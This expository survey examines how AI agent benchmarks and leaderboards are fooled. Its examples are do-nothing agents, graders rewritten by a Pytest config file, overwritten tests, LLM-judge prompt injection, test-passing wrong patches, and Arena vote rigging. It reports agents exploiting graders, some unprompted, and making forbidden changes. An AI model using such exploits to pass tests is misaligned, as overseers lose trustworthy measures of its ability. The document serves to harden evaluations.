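WebArena's do-nothing problem is much smaller. Some of its tasks are impossible, and the agent is supposed to recognize this. The answer key for these tasks contains "N/A", but the LLM judge that compares replies with the key also accepts an empty reply. A do-nothing agent therefore passes 4.4% of the benchmark, according to Zhu and colleagues. That is too little to put such an agent near the top, but it could change the order of two systems a few points apart if one of them often returns nothing.

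WebArena's judge misjudges the text, whereas τ-bench's database check correctly reports that nothing changed. The judge also makes mistakes on ordinary replies. In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the judge and WebArena's substring matching, which has the same weakness as τ-bench's, together inflate agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

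CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. Its agents did act, but some of its checks accepted far less than a successful attack. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang say they found one such check in mock runs before the new release, when an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a complex task that seemed too hard for it.

The task was to make the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The harness checked only whether the server had received a request, so the agent could pass by contacting the server directly over the test network. After the developers restricted the server to requests from the application, which affected three tasks, agents' success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

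The other major fix affected nine tasks, in which agents had to extract information from a database by measuring delays in its responses. The harness counted an attack as successful if the database's log contained a command that causes a delay, even if the command was in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires agents to retrieve data from a particular column. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 points. Two other tasks had counted a failed login as a success.

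### Refusing as a skill

There is good reason to keep the τ-bench tasks in which customers make forbidden requests. An airline's agent needs to turn these requests down, and a benchmark without them would reward agents that do whatever customers ask. The airline tasks also detect a mistake that agents do make. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without extra safeguards, agents made a change that the policy forbade in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones.

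When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Without the rules, GPT-4o did much worse than an agent that did nothing, presumably in part because it granted requests that it should have refused.

A failure on one of these tasks shows that the agent did something it shouldn't have, but a pass doesn't show why it left the database unchanged. If the agent also completes most of the tasks that require a change, it probably passed by refusing, but if it completes few of them, it may have crashed, got stuck or given up. The defence therefore justifies including the tasks, but not giving full credit for an unchanged database.

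The same ambiguity affects Im's own rule-based check, which compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The check caught all 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed a forbidden change. But it records a "correct refusal" whenever no change was expected and none occurred, so the do-nothing agent would get the same label.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to require the agent to tell the customer that it can't do what they ask. The do-nothing agent would then fail, but if the harness accepts any refusal, a null model that sends everyone the same apology would still score 38% on the airline tasks, as the do-nothing agent did. The check should also require the agent to give the right reason for refusing, such as the customer's ticket type.

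Checking the reason probably takes an LLM judge, and Im's results suggest using one cautiously. The main judge in that study passed 10 or 11 of the 11 conversations that contained a forbidden change, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A judge could supplement the database check here but should not replace it.

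A benchmark can also require the relevant lookup. In the non-refundable ticket example, the harness could check the log to see whether the agent opened the reservation before refusing. This check is simple to run and needs no judge. But a script that always opens the reservation and then refuses would pass, and a good agent might fail if it found the same information in a way the designers had not expected.

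A stricter approach is to pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that looks the same to the customer. For example, one ticket is refundable and the other isn't. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always agrees then scores zero, and one that chooses at random would get credit for at most a quarter of the pairs. This approach requires more tasks, and a mistake in either half spoils the pair.

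The table shows which dummies could still get credit for a forbidden request.

| What the harness requires | Do-nothing agent | Same refusal every time | Opens the reservation, then always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final state only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Final state and any stated refusal | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Final state, stated refusal and lookup | Fails | Fails | Passes |
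| Correct handling of both requests in a pair | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Balancing the task types doesn't have the same effect as pairing them. If half of the tasks called for no change and the harness still scored each task separately, the do-nothing agent would get 50%. Cutting that share to 10% would lower its score to 10%, but only five of 50 tasks would then test whether agents can refuse.

Reporting the two types separately needs no new tasks. Suppose one agent passes 17 of the 19 airline tasks that call for no change and 3 of the other 31, while another passes 5 and 15. Both score 40% overall, but the first does little except refuse and the second often makes changes it shouldn't. The do-nothing agent would score 19 out of 19 and 0 out of 31. Of the four repairs, this is the easiest to apply to existing results, as long as the evaluator kept each task's score.

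τ-bench already contained a better kind of refusal task. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. But the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, so the agent can cancel the ticket instead, and the customer agrees to this. The agent has to refuse one request and then carry out another, so a do-nothing agent fails.

### Later versions

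According to Barres, one of its authors, τ²-bench came out in June 2025, a month before Zhu and colleagues' paper. τ²-bench fixed some code and added a telecom troubleshooting domain. An agent that does nothing should fail a task in that domain if the task starts with a fault the agent has to help repair.

*When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026) documents how the scoring changed between two releases. In October 2025, the airline and retail tasks still used the original database check and text check. In the March 2026 release, 112 of the 114 retail tasks have a database check and a list of statements about the conversation for an LLM to judge, but the list is empty for 72 of them. The airline tasks kept the original two checks, so a do-nothing agent can still pass any that require no database change and no particular text.

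The March release also corrected many of the tasks. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, credits outside audits, including one by Amazon, with finding wrong expected actions and ambiguities. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, does not give a new do-nothing score, and nobody else appears to have published one for τ²-bench or its later releases. The airline and retail domains remain in use, for example in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build customer-service agents.

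Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard carries a warning that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. It lists 13 agents with scores from 21.3% to 58.8%, four of them below 38%. The university's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard keeps the other 26 tasks, on which the agents score from 32.1% to 83.1%. Neither leaderboard has a row for a do-nothing agent.

The cleaning removed tasks with wrong answer keys, contradictions of the policy, ambiguous instructions or impossible dates. The listed reasons did not include being passable by doing nothing, so the do-nothing agent's score on the clean version could be anywhere from zero, if all 19 tasks it passes were removed, to 73% (19 out of 26), if none were. It would be about 38% if the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails were removed in proportion. Running the agent on the clean version would give the actual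 score with almost no effort.

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang likewise report no do-nothing run for CVE-Bench v2.0. Such a run would probably be less useful there, since even the flawed checks they describe required the agent to send a request. A better dummy agent for that benchmark would make a minimal attempt, such as one login with a wrong password.

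## Agent benchmarks passed by interfering with the grading

A do-nothing agent passes only the tasks whose starting state already counts as success. An agent that acts can pass many more without doing the work if it can change something the grader relies on. Coding and computer-use benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this because they have to let the agent write files and run programs, and many then run the grader in the same environment. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported exploit submissions that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

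### Test results that the agent can rewrite

SWE-bench Verified grades each patch inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The harness applies the patch to the project's code, runs the project's tests in the same container, and reads the results from the test program's printed output. It also restores the benchmark's own test files, so an agent gains nothing by deleting or weakening a failing test.

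But a patch can add new files, and the harness leaves those in place. Pytest, a common test program for Python, automatically loads a certain kind of configuration file if the project contains one. Programmers normally use these files to do things like change how Pytest presents its results. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line file that makes Pytest report every test as passed. They submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks, which makes the submission a null model as well as an exploit. It passed every task without fixing any of the bugs.

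The harness protected the test files, but the score also depended on the program that ran the tests, its settings and its printed output. The agent could influence all three, so the harness should not have trusted them.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could read and write. This kept the tests secret, but Zhu and colleagues point out that anyone can list the files in such an archive and overwrite them without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any task.

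### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. The examples in the table come from their audit.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share files, programs or a process | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that the patch has changed |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | NetArena, a network-management benchmark, publishes 5,000 questions with their answers |
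| Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's text as program code | AgentBench's database grader does this with some answers |
| LLM-judge prompt injection | The judge can mistake the agent's text for instructions | WebArena puts answers into the judge's prompt without separators |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right string | WebArena accepts a long list of numbers if the right one is in it |
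| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring rules skip a check or treat an error as success | MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, does not count a submission that crashes the scorer as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have produced itself | FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | An AgentBench component can control the other containers on its host machine |

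Simpler dummy submissions can expose some of these flaws. The agent that sent τ-bench's customers the whole database exploited weak string matching, and Zheng and colleagues' constant response was a prompt injection. Wang and colleagues count any task that an agent passes with empty responses as having an evaluation logic gap.

Flaws can also combine. Unrestricted internet access becomes a serious problem if the answers are on a public website, though it does no harm if nothing useful is online.

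### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. **Map the harness.** The agent finds the scoring code, the task files and any LLM judges, and lists every task. It also notes each place where something the tested system controls reaches the grader.
2. **Scan for flaws.** It checks for each of the eight classes, cites the lines of code responsible, and records which tasks each flaw affects and how severe it is. Standard programs that search code for risky patterns provide leads.
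3. **Build and run an exploit.** It writes an exploit, runs the benchmark, looks at the tasks that still fail, and revises the exploit until it can't raise the score further.

The last stage gives stronger evidence than a tool like BenchGuard, which only reads a benchmark's files, because the official scorer awards points for exploiting the flaw.

BenchJack limits the exploit to what a tested model could see and do. If the benchmark has a working agent program, BenchJack uses it and replaces only the language model with a script that returns prepared responses, so the exploit has the same tools as any real entrant. The exploit is also not allowed to use memorised answers or rely on setup mistakes by the evaluator.

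At least two of the exploits seem to stretch these rules. WebArena's harness sent requests for the agent's model and the judge's model to the same address, so the prepared script also answered as the judge and approved its own work. A real model under test could not do that, but it could still have opened the answer file in the browser, which the exploit also did. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded the original competition data and repeated the benchmark's split into training and test sets, which revealed the hidden labels. BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat, but MLE-bench gives its agents internet access, so a tested model could have done the same.

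### Results on ten benchmarks

The table gives the number of tasks that each exploit passed. The last column shows what a new exploit achieved after a coding agent patched the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original exploit | New exploit after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
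| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |

AgentBench is the exception because it combines several types of task with separate graders. The exploit took over the database grader and passed all 300 database tasks, but none of the others. On SkillsBench, which tests coding agents, the nine original failures came from a technical problem with containers, not a defence.

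These scores are lower bounds on what an exploit could achieve. Buntz (April 2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an earlier exploit agent from the same university had scored 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack's exploit later passed every OSWorld task.

### Why one design flaw can outweigh many bugs

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and flaws that affect every task are far more serious.

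The number of flaws an audit finds is a poor guide to how high a worthless entry could score. Suppose a benchmark with 500 tasks has 40 bugs that each expose one task, plus a design flaw that exposes all 500. An exploit could still score 100% if the developers fixed all 40 bugs, but at most 8% if they fixed only the design flaw.

The audit found fewer isolation failures than flaws of several other classes, but isolation failures tended to expose every task at once, and exploiting them required no knowledge of the individual tasks. Isolation failures and untrusted output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores. Neither prompt injection nor excessive permissions was the main cause on any of the ten benchmarks.

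### Patches that held and patches that didn't

The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, its success rate fell by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro.

Terminal-Bench's patched harness printed a secret random code before and after the test results and ignored any text outside the two codes. This was a sensible defense, but the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that ran them. The forged results then appeared between two genuine codes. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the new exploit padded its files past that size.

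Wang and colleagues conclude that patches hold best when the grader reads data from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. The four repairable benchmarks already had stronger isolation, fixed scoring rules and structured data instead of free text. In OSWorld, for instance, the agent works on a virtual machine and the grader runs outside it.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both test patches to real software. The repaired Pro harness cut off the network, made its own working files read-only, and interpreted the test output outside the container. The new exploit passed 23% of Pro's tasks, compared with 80% of Verified's. It passed 171 of Pro's 266 Python tasks and none of the 465 in other languages. The test output still came from inside the container, where a configuration file hidden in a subfolder could falsify it.

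Isolating the agent from the hidden labels doesn't prevent cheating if the answers are public. After patches to MLE-bench removed the labels from the agent's container, a new exploit still passed 74 of 75 competitions by matching test items to the original data online.

Wang and colleagues then put the four repairable benchmarks through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The problems left after the first round were fairly ordinary. OSWorld still had impossible tasks, which an agent could pass by waiting three times and then declaring failure, and WebArena had short-answer questions, which a long list of numbers and common words could satisfy.

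Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, not that none exists. The loop also has no agent that checks whether correct solutions still pass. One MLE-bench patch, for example, required entries to beat the gold-medal threshold instead of equalling it. In one competition the threshold was already a perfect score, so the patch stopped the exploit from winning gold but would also stop a flawless honest entry.

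### Adding a solver to the loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to make graders harder to exploit. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver attempts the task without exploiting the grader. The fixer's change takes effect only if the solver still passes.

An experiment on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, shows the value of the solver. To save time, the researchers left it out and checked each change against a reference solution instead, which can't show whether other correct solutions pass. The loop reduced the success rate of a stronger model's attacks from 76% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution in the test set. The fixer had blocked the standard function for loading custom code, and nobody noticed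 because the reference solution did not use that function. After the researchers had the fixer relax the rules, the grader accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts, as it had before the repairs, and still stopped every attack.

The results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks were less dramatic with a real solver in the loop. The attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one debugging task, the fixer added a check that blocked fake solutions but also rejected reasonable ones that used a slightly different method.

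This method cannot fix some tasks. One asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no grader running there can tell whether the agent overwrote the file.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how often agents find exploits without seeing the grader. They asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 terminal tasks, giving them only the task and its environment. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is far below BenchJack's near-perfect scores, as expected for models that could not read the scoring code.

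### Separating the grader first

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the same audit, with the same models and the same 3,632 successful attacks. But it counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so the share of exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be anywhere from 15% to 53%.

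Their own method moves the grader out of the agent's reach before any repairs begin. It runs the reference solution and records which files change. From then on, the harness copies only those files from an agent's work into a fresh environment and grades them there. A weaker model then alternates between attack and repair in a loop. When attacking, it may read the grader's code, which partly makes up for its weakness.

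As a test of the result, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Version of the benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks after reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate grader only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
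| Separate grader and repair loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Repair loop without separate grader | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Both, but without checks on the repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Isolating the grader stopped most of the known exploits and did not harm honest attempts. Without isolation, 82% of those exploits still worked even after many rounds of repair. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that isolation has to come first.

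But separation barely hindered an attacker who had read the grader. One reason is that a software test has to run the submitted code, so some of the agent's work always enters the grader's environment. In one task, the harness copied the agent's whole working folder, including fake tests. After the fixer restricted the copying to one source file, the hacker used that file to disable a comparison function the tests relied on. The fixer replaced the function, and the hacker found a way to overwrite the replacement. It took several more repairs before three attacks by Opus 5 all failed.

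Repeated rounds of repair blocked more attacks than a single repair. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks and made one repair, at least 72.5% of the informed attacks still worked, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

Results on KernelBench also depend on what the attacker knows. After Zeng and colleagues' repairs, 81.1% of Opus 5's attacks succeeded with access to the grader, but none succeeded without it, even with known exploits as hints. Zhong and colleagues' 0% on the same benchmark also comes from attackers who had not seen the grader. An informed attacker is realistic for a public benchmark because any entrant can read the code.

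### Tests that accept wrong patches

Even a perfectly isolated grader can credit bad work if its tests are weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied this problem in coding tasks that developers use to train and test models. A language model saw the bug report, the relevant tests and part of the correct fix, then wrote a patch intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. These attacks did not touch the grader.

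Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the correct one on a range of inputs and counted the passing patch as an exploit if the two behaved differently. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a wrong patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure was 57.8%. One patch worked only for the exact file names in the test. The tasks came from just two software projects, so the rates may not apply to the whole benchmark.

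"Wrong" is also a broad label, because two sound fixes can differ on inputs nobody considered. Counting only tasks where the difference showed up on a case described in the bug report gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%. When Rajan withheld the correct fix from Sonnet 5.5, the rate under the broader definition fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. In that condition, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were the correct fix, so counting every pass as a successful attack would have substantially overstated the total.

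Adding better tests is difficult. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them failed when run on the correct fix. An LLM judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one had been. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, yet simple attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

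Weak tests can also let wrong solutions into training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. On a case described in the task, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes.

### Is this trivial with system access?

A dishonest submitter who runs the harness controls the computer and can change the scores stored on it, so exploits of this kind reveal nothing surprising. Zhong and colleagues call this developer-assisted cheating and agree that no change to the grader can prevent it, because the submitter can give the agent the answers. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* similarly treats a submitter who alters the benchmark, or gives the agent task-specific information, as a cheater. For agents that exploit loopholes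 by themselves, Terminal-Bench plans to have an AI judge examine every passing attempt.

BenchJack mostly addresses the second problem. Apart from cases like the WebArena judge, its exploits use access that the benchmark gives to every agent it tests. Much of that access is unnecessary. An agent needs to edit a project's source code, but not the program that reports the test results. The design is worse because the exploits are technically simple, so a capable agent could find them while looking for any way to pass, as some models have done unprompted.

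The objection is stronger against a different conclusion, namely that existing scores must be false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they show only what an exploit could do, not that leading models use these exploits in normal runs. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose checking three things in the records of a run: whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether it earned credit that way. They measure the effect as

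G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

If an agent scores 1.0 after finding the answers and 0.3 when it repeats the task without access to them, G is 0.7. If an agent never opened the file containing the answers, the flaw still needs fixing, but the agent's score is valid.

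## Leaderboards climbed by repeated submission

A leaderboard can rank systems wrongly even if its tasks are good and its scorer makes no errors. Each score an entrant sees reveals a little about the hidden answers, and an entrant who submits often enough can use that information to climb without improving the system.

### Climbing with random labels

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no items with a secret answer key. An entrant who knows nothing about the items submits k sets of random answers and sees the score of each. If a set scores below half, the entrant reverses all its answers, so 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The final submission gives each item its most common answer across the k sets, after any reversals.

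The expected accuracy follows in three steps:

1. The accuracy of a random set has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, the average set therefore has an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/√(2πn).
2. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn). The standard deviation of that number is about √k/2, so the excess is z = √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations.
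3. The majority is right with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small z this is about 1/2 + z/√(2π).

Substituting z gives

expected accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n)

With n = 10,000 and k = 400, the square root is 0.2 and the accuracy is about 56.4%, almost 13 standard deviations above the 50% chance floor for a single submission. Submitting the best of the 400 random sets would give only about 51.5%. Combining them works better because each set's small edge over chance comes from different items.

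Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed a version that discards the sets scoring below half instead of reversing them, and proved that its advantage also grows in proportion to √(k/n). By the calculation above, discarding half the sets would lower the example's result to about 54.5%. They also showed that rounding the published scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding is coarse, because the method needs scores accurate only to about 1/√n, which is one percentage point on 10,000 items. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, was rounding to five decimal places.

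The same submission falls back to 50% on fresh items. The entrant used scores on the old items to decide which sets to reverse, and those scores contain no information about random labels on other items. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition in which the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The public score climbed steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

For this reason, Kaggle uses a separate part of the test to determine its winners. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which the organiser has never reported a score. This works for a competition with a closing date. A permanent leaderboard has no final round, so it needs either a supply of new items or some limit on what its scores reveal.

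### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits what the scores reveal. The organiser chooses a margin η, and for each new submission the harness does the following:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the test.
2. If it beats the entrant's previous best published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise publish the previous best again.

In the example with 10,000 items, let η be one percentage point, which is two standard deviations for random labels. Suppose the first random set scores 50.3% and the leaderboard publishes it as 50%. About one set in 44 will exceed 51% and move the published score. After that, a set has to exceed 52% to move it again, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. Nearly all of the 400 submissions therefore produce the same uninformative response.

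The general proof relies on the same idea. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the published score can rise only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of different histories an entrant could see, and so how closely later submissions can fit the test. For a suitable η, the published score is, with high probability, within

C · (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission, where C is a constant. Going from 4 submissions to 400 multiplies the random-label gain on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but it raises this bound by only about 13%.

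The guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With n = 10,000 and k = 400, the expression is about 0.11, or 11 points, before multiplying by C, which is more than the 6.4 points that the random labels gained without any protection. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, however, the Ladder showed only a small bias even when they adapted the attack to it. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between the guarantee and this limit with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

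This protection gives honest entrants less feedback. A team that improves its system by 0.6 points sees no change under a one-point margin, and cannot tell whether its idea helped. Blum and Hardt reduce this problem with a version that sets the margin automatically, at s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in errors between the new submission and the previous best. On a 10,000-item test, the margin is about 0.1 points if the two submissions differ in correctness on only 100 items, and about 0.7 points if they are unrelated and random.

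Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams through this version of the Ladder. In the top ten, two teams swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The Ladder did little harm there, but the replay doesn't show a benefit because the competition had little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest that low overfitting may be common because entrants who only check whether a new system clearly beats their old one already behave as the Ladder would make them.

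An entrant can get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

### Choosing among private variants

A leaderboard based on human votes has no answer key to leak, but an entrant can still submit several versions of a model and publish only the best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives each model a rating R and fits the ratings to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model:

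P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 17 points means winning 52.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several estimates is probably too high. If a company enters 27 equally good variants and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will on average be about 20 points above its true value.

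*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test model variants privately and publish only the scores they chose. The researchers identified private variants tested between January and March 2025, including 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

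Their estimates of the benefit are less certain. They say in one place that testing 20 simulated variants raises the best score by about 50 points, and in another that testing 10 raises it by about 100. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

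The two sides are partly measuring different things. Choosing the highest score selects for luck, but it also selects for variants that voters prefer, and Arena considers it good that companies can find their best model. New votes correct only for luck, as fresh test items would, but more slowly if the old votes still count. For example, if 3,000 votes produced an 11-point bias and the leaderboard adds 2,000 new ones, about 6.6 points of the bias remain.

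Choosing a model version because voters really prefer it can also mislead. In April 2025 the platform said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes would not have revealed the customisation, because voters may well have preferred that version.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its April 2026 policy, all providers can test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and Arena shares the results with them privately. If a tested model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Arena also has a commercial interest in testing models. Its paid evaluation service has reached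 $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Duplicate and random entries as probes

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

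Arena correctly answered that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are about ±21 points, and if they are 95% intervals, two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that published only the better copy would still have gained four places through noise. Arena now shows a rank spread beside each rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the confidence intervals, so readers can see that a four-place difference may be noise.

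A null model could not have measured this, because human voters would rank it last and the leaderboard would look sound. Two copies of a good model have equal ability, so any gap between their scores comes from the measurement, and both copies sit in the part of the table where readers compare models. One pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but more copies would take up more of the volunteers' time, so Singh and colleagues stopped at two.

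Random labels test for a different fault, whether the published scores leak information about the test labels. A single random submission scores about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, as a null model does. An organiser can submit many sets of random labels and use the published scores to combine them. Anything the combined submission scores above 50% is due to leakage.

Duplicates submitted to audit a ranking can also change it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) used Arena's ratings from January 2026 to simulate producers who enter clones and get credit for the highest-ranked one. A single clone lifted some models by seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models.

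### Rigging the votes

An entrant can also manipulate the votes. Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, so a cheater must recognise the target model from its writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) identified models with more than 95% accuracy, using simple classifiers that count the words in replies to prepared prompts. The researchers then used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate a cheater who votes for the target whenever it seems to appear and otherwise abstains.

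| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted, with or without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The values in the last column are much larger because Arena picks the models at random and the target seldom appears. Without any defences, the main cost would be building the classifier, at about $440.

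*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheater can also raise a target model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model fits all ratings together, so a vote against a rival lowers the rival's rating even when the target isn't involved. In simulations where the cheater knew every model's identity, 20,000 rigged votes raised a target by about ten places, compared with about four when the cheater voted only on the target. Some gains took only hundreds of votes. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the cheater had to guess the identities, the average gain was three to five places.

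*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested further methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same gain on Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, might take about 100,000 rigged votes.

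Two of their methods require no dishonest votes:

- **Adding other models.** Ten copies of a model that loses to the target but usually beats its rivals can push those rivals down. One target rose from 19th to 4th.
- **Choosing favourable prompts.** A cheater writes prompts in a language where the target does relatively well, then votes honestly. Prompts in Croatian raised Llama-3.1-8B from 38th to 23rd.

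Using both together raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten.

All of these results come from offline simulations. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig its leaderboard. It already had bot protection, rate limits, checks for suspicious voting and a filter for replies that reveal a model's name, and it was adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. These measures make rigging harder, mainly by forcing a cheater to spread the work over many accounts. But behavioural checks are easy to evade. When Min and colleagues' simulated cheater cast about 20% of its votes normally, a detector's accuracy fell to 20%, while the target lost less than 15% of its gain in rank.

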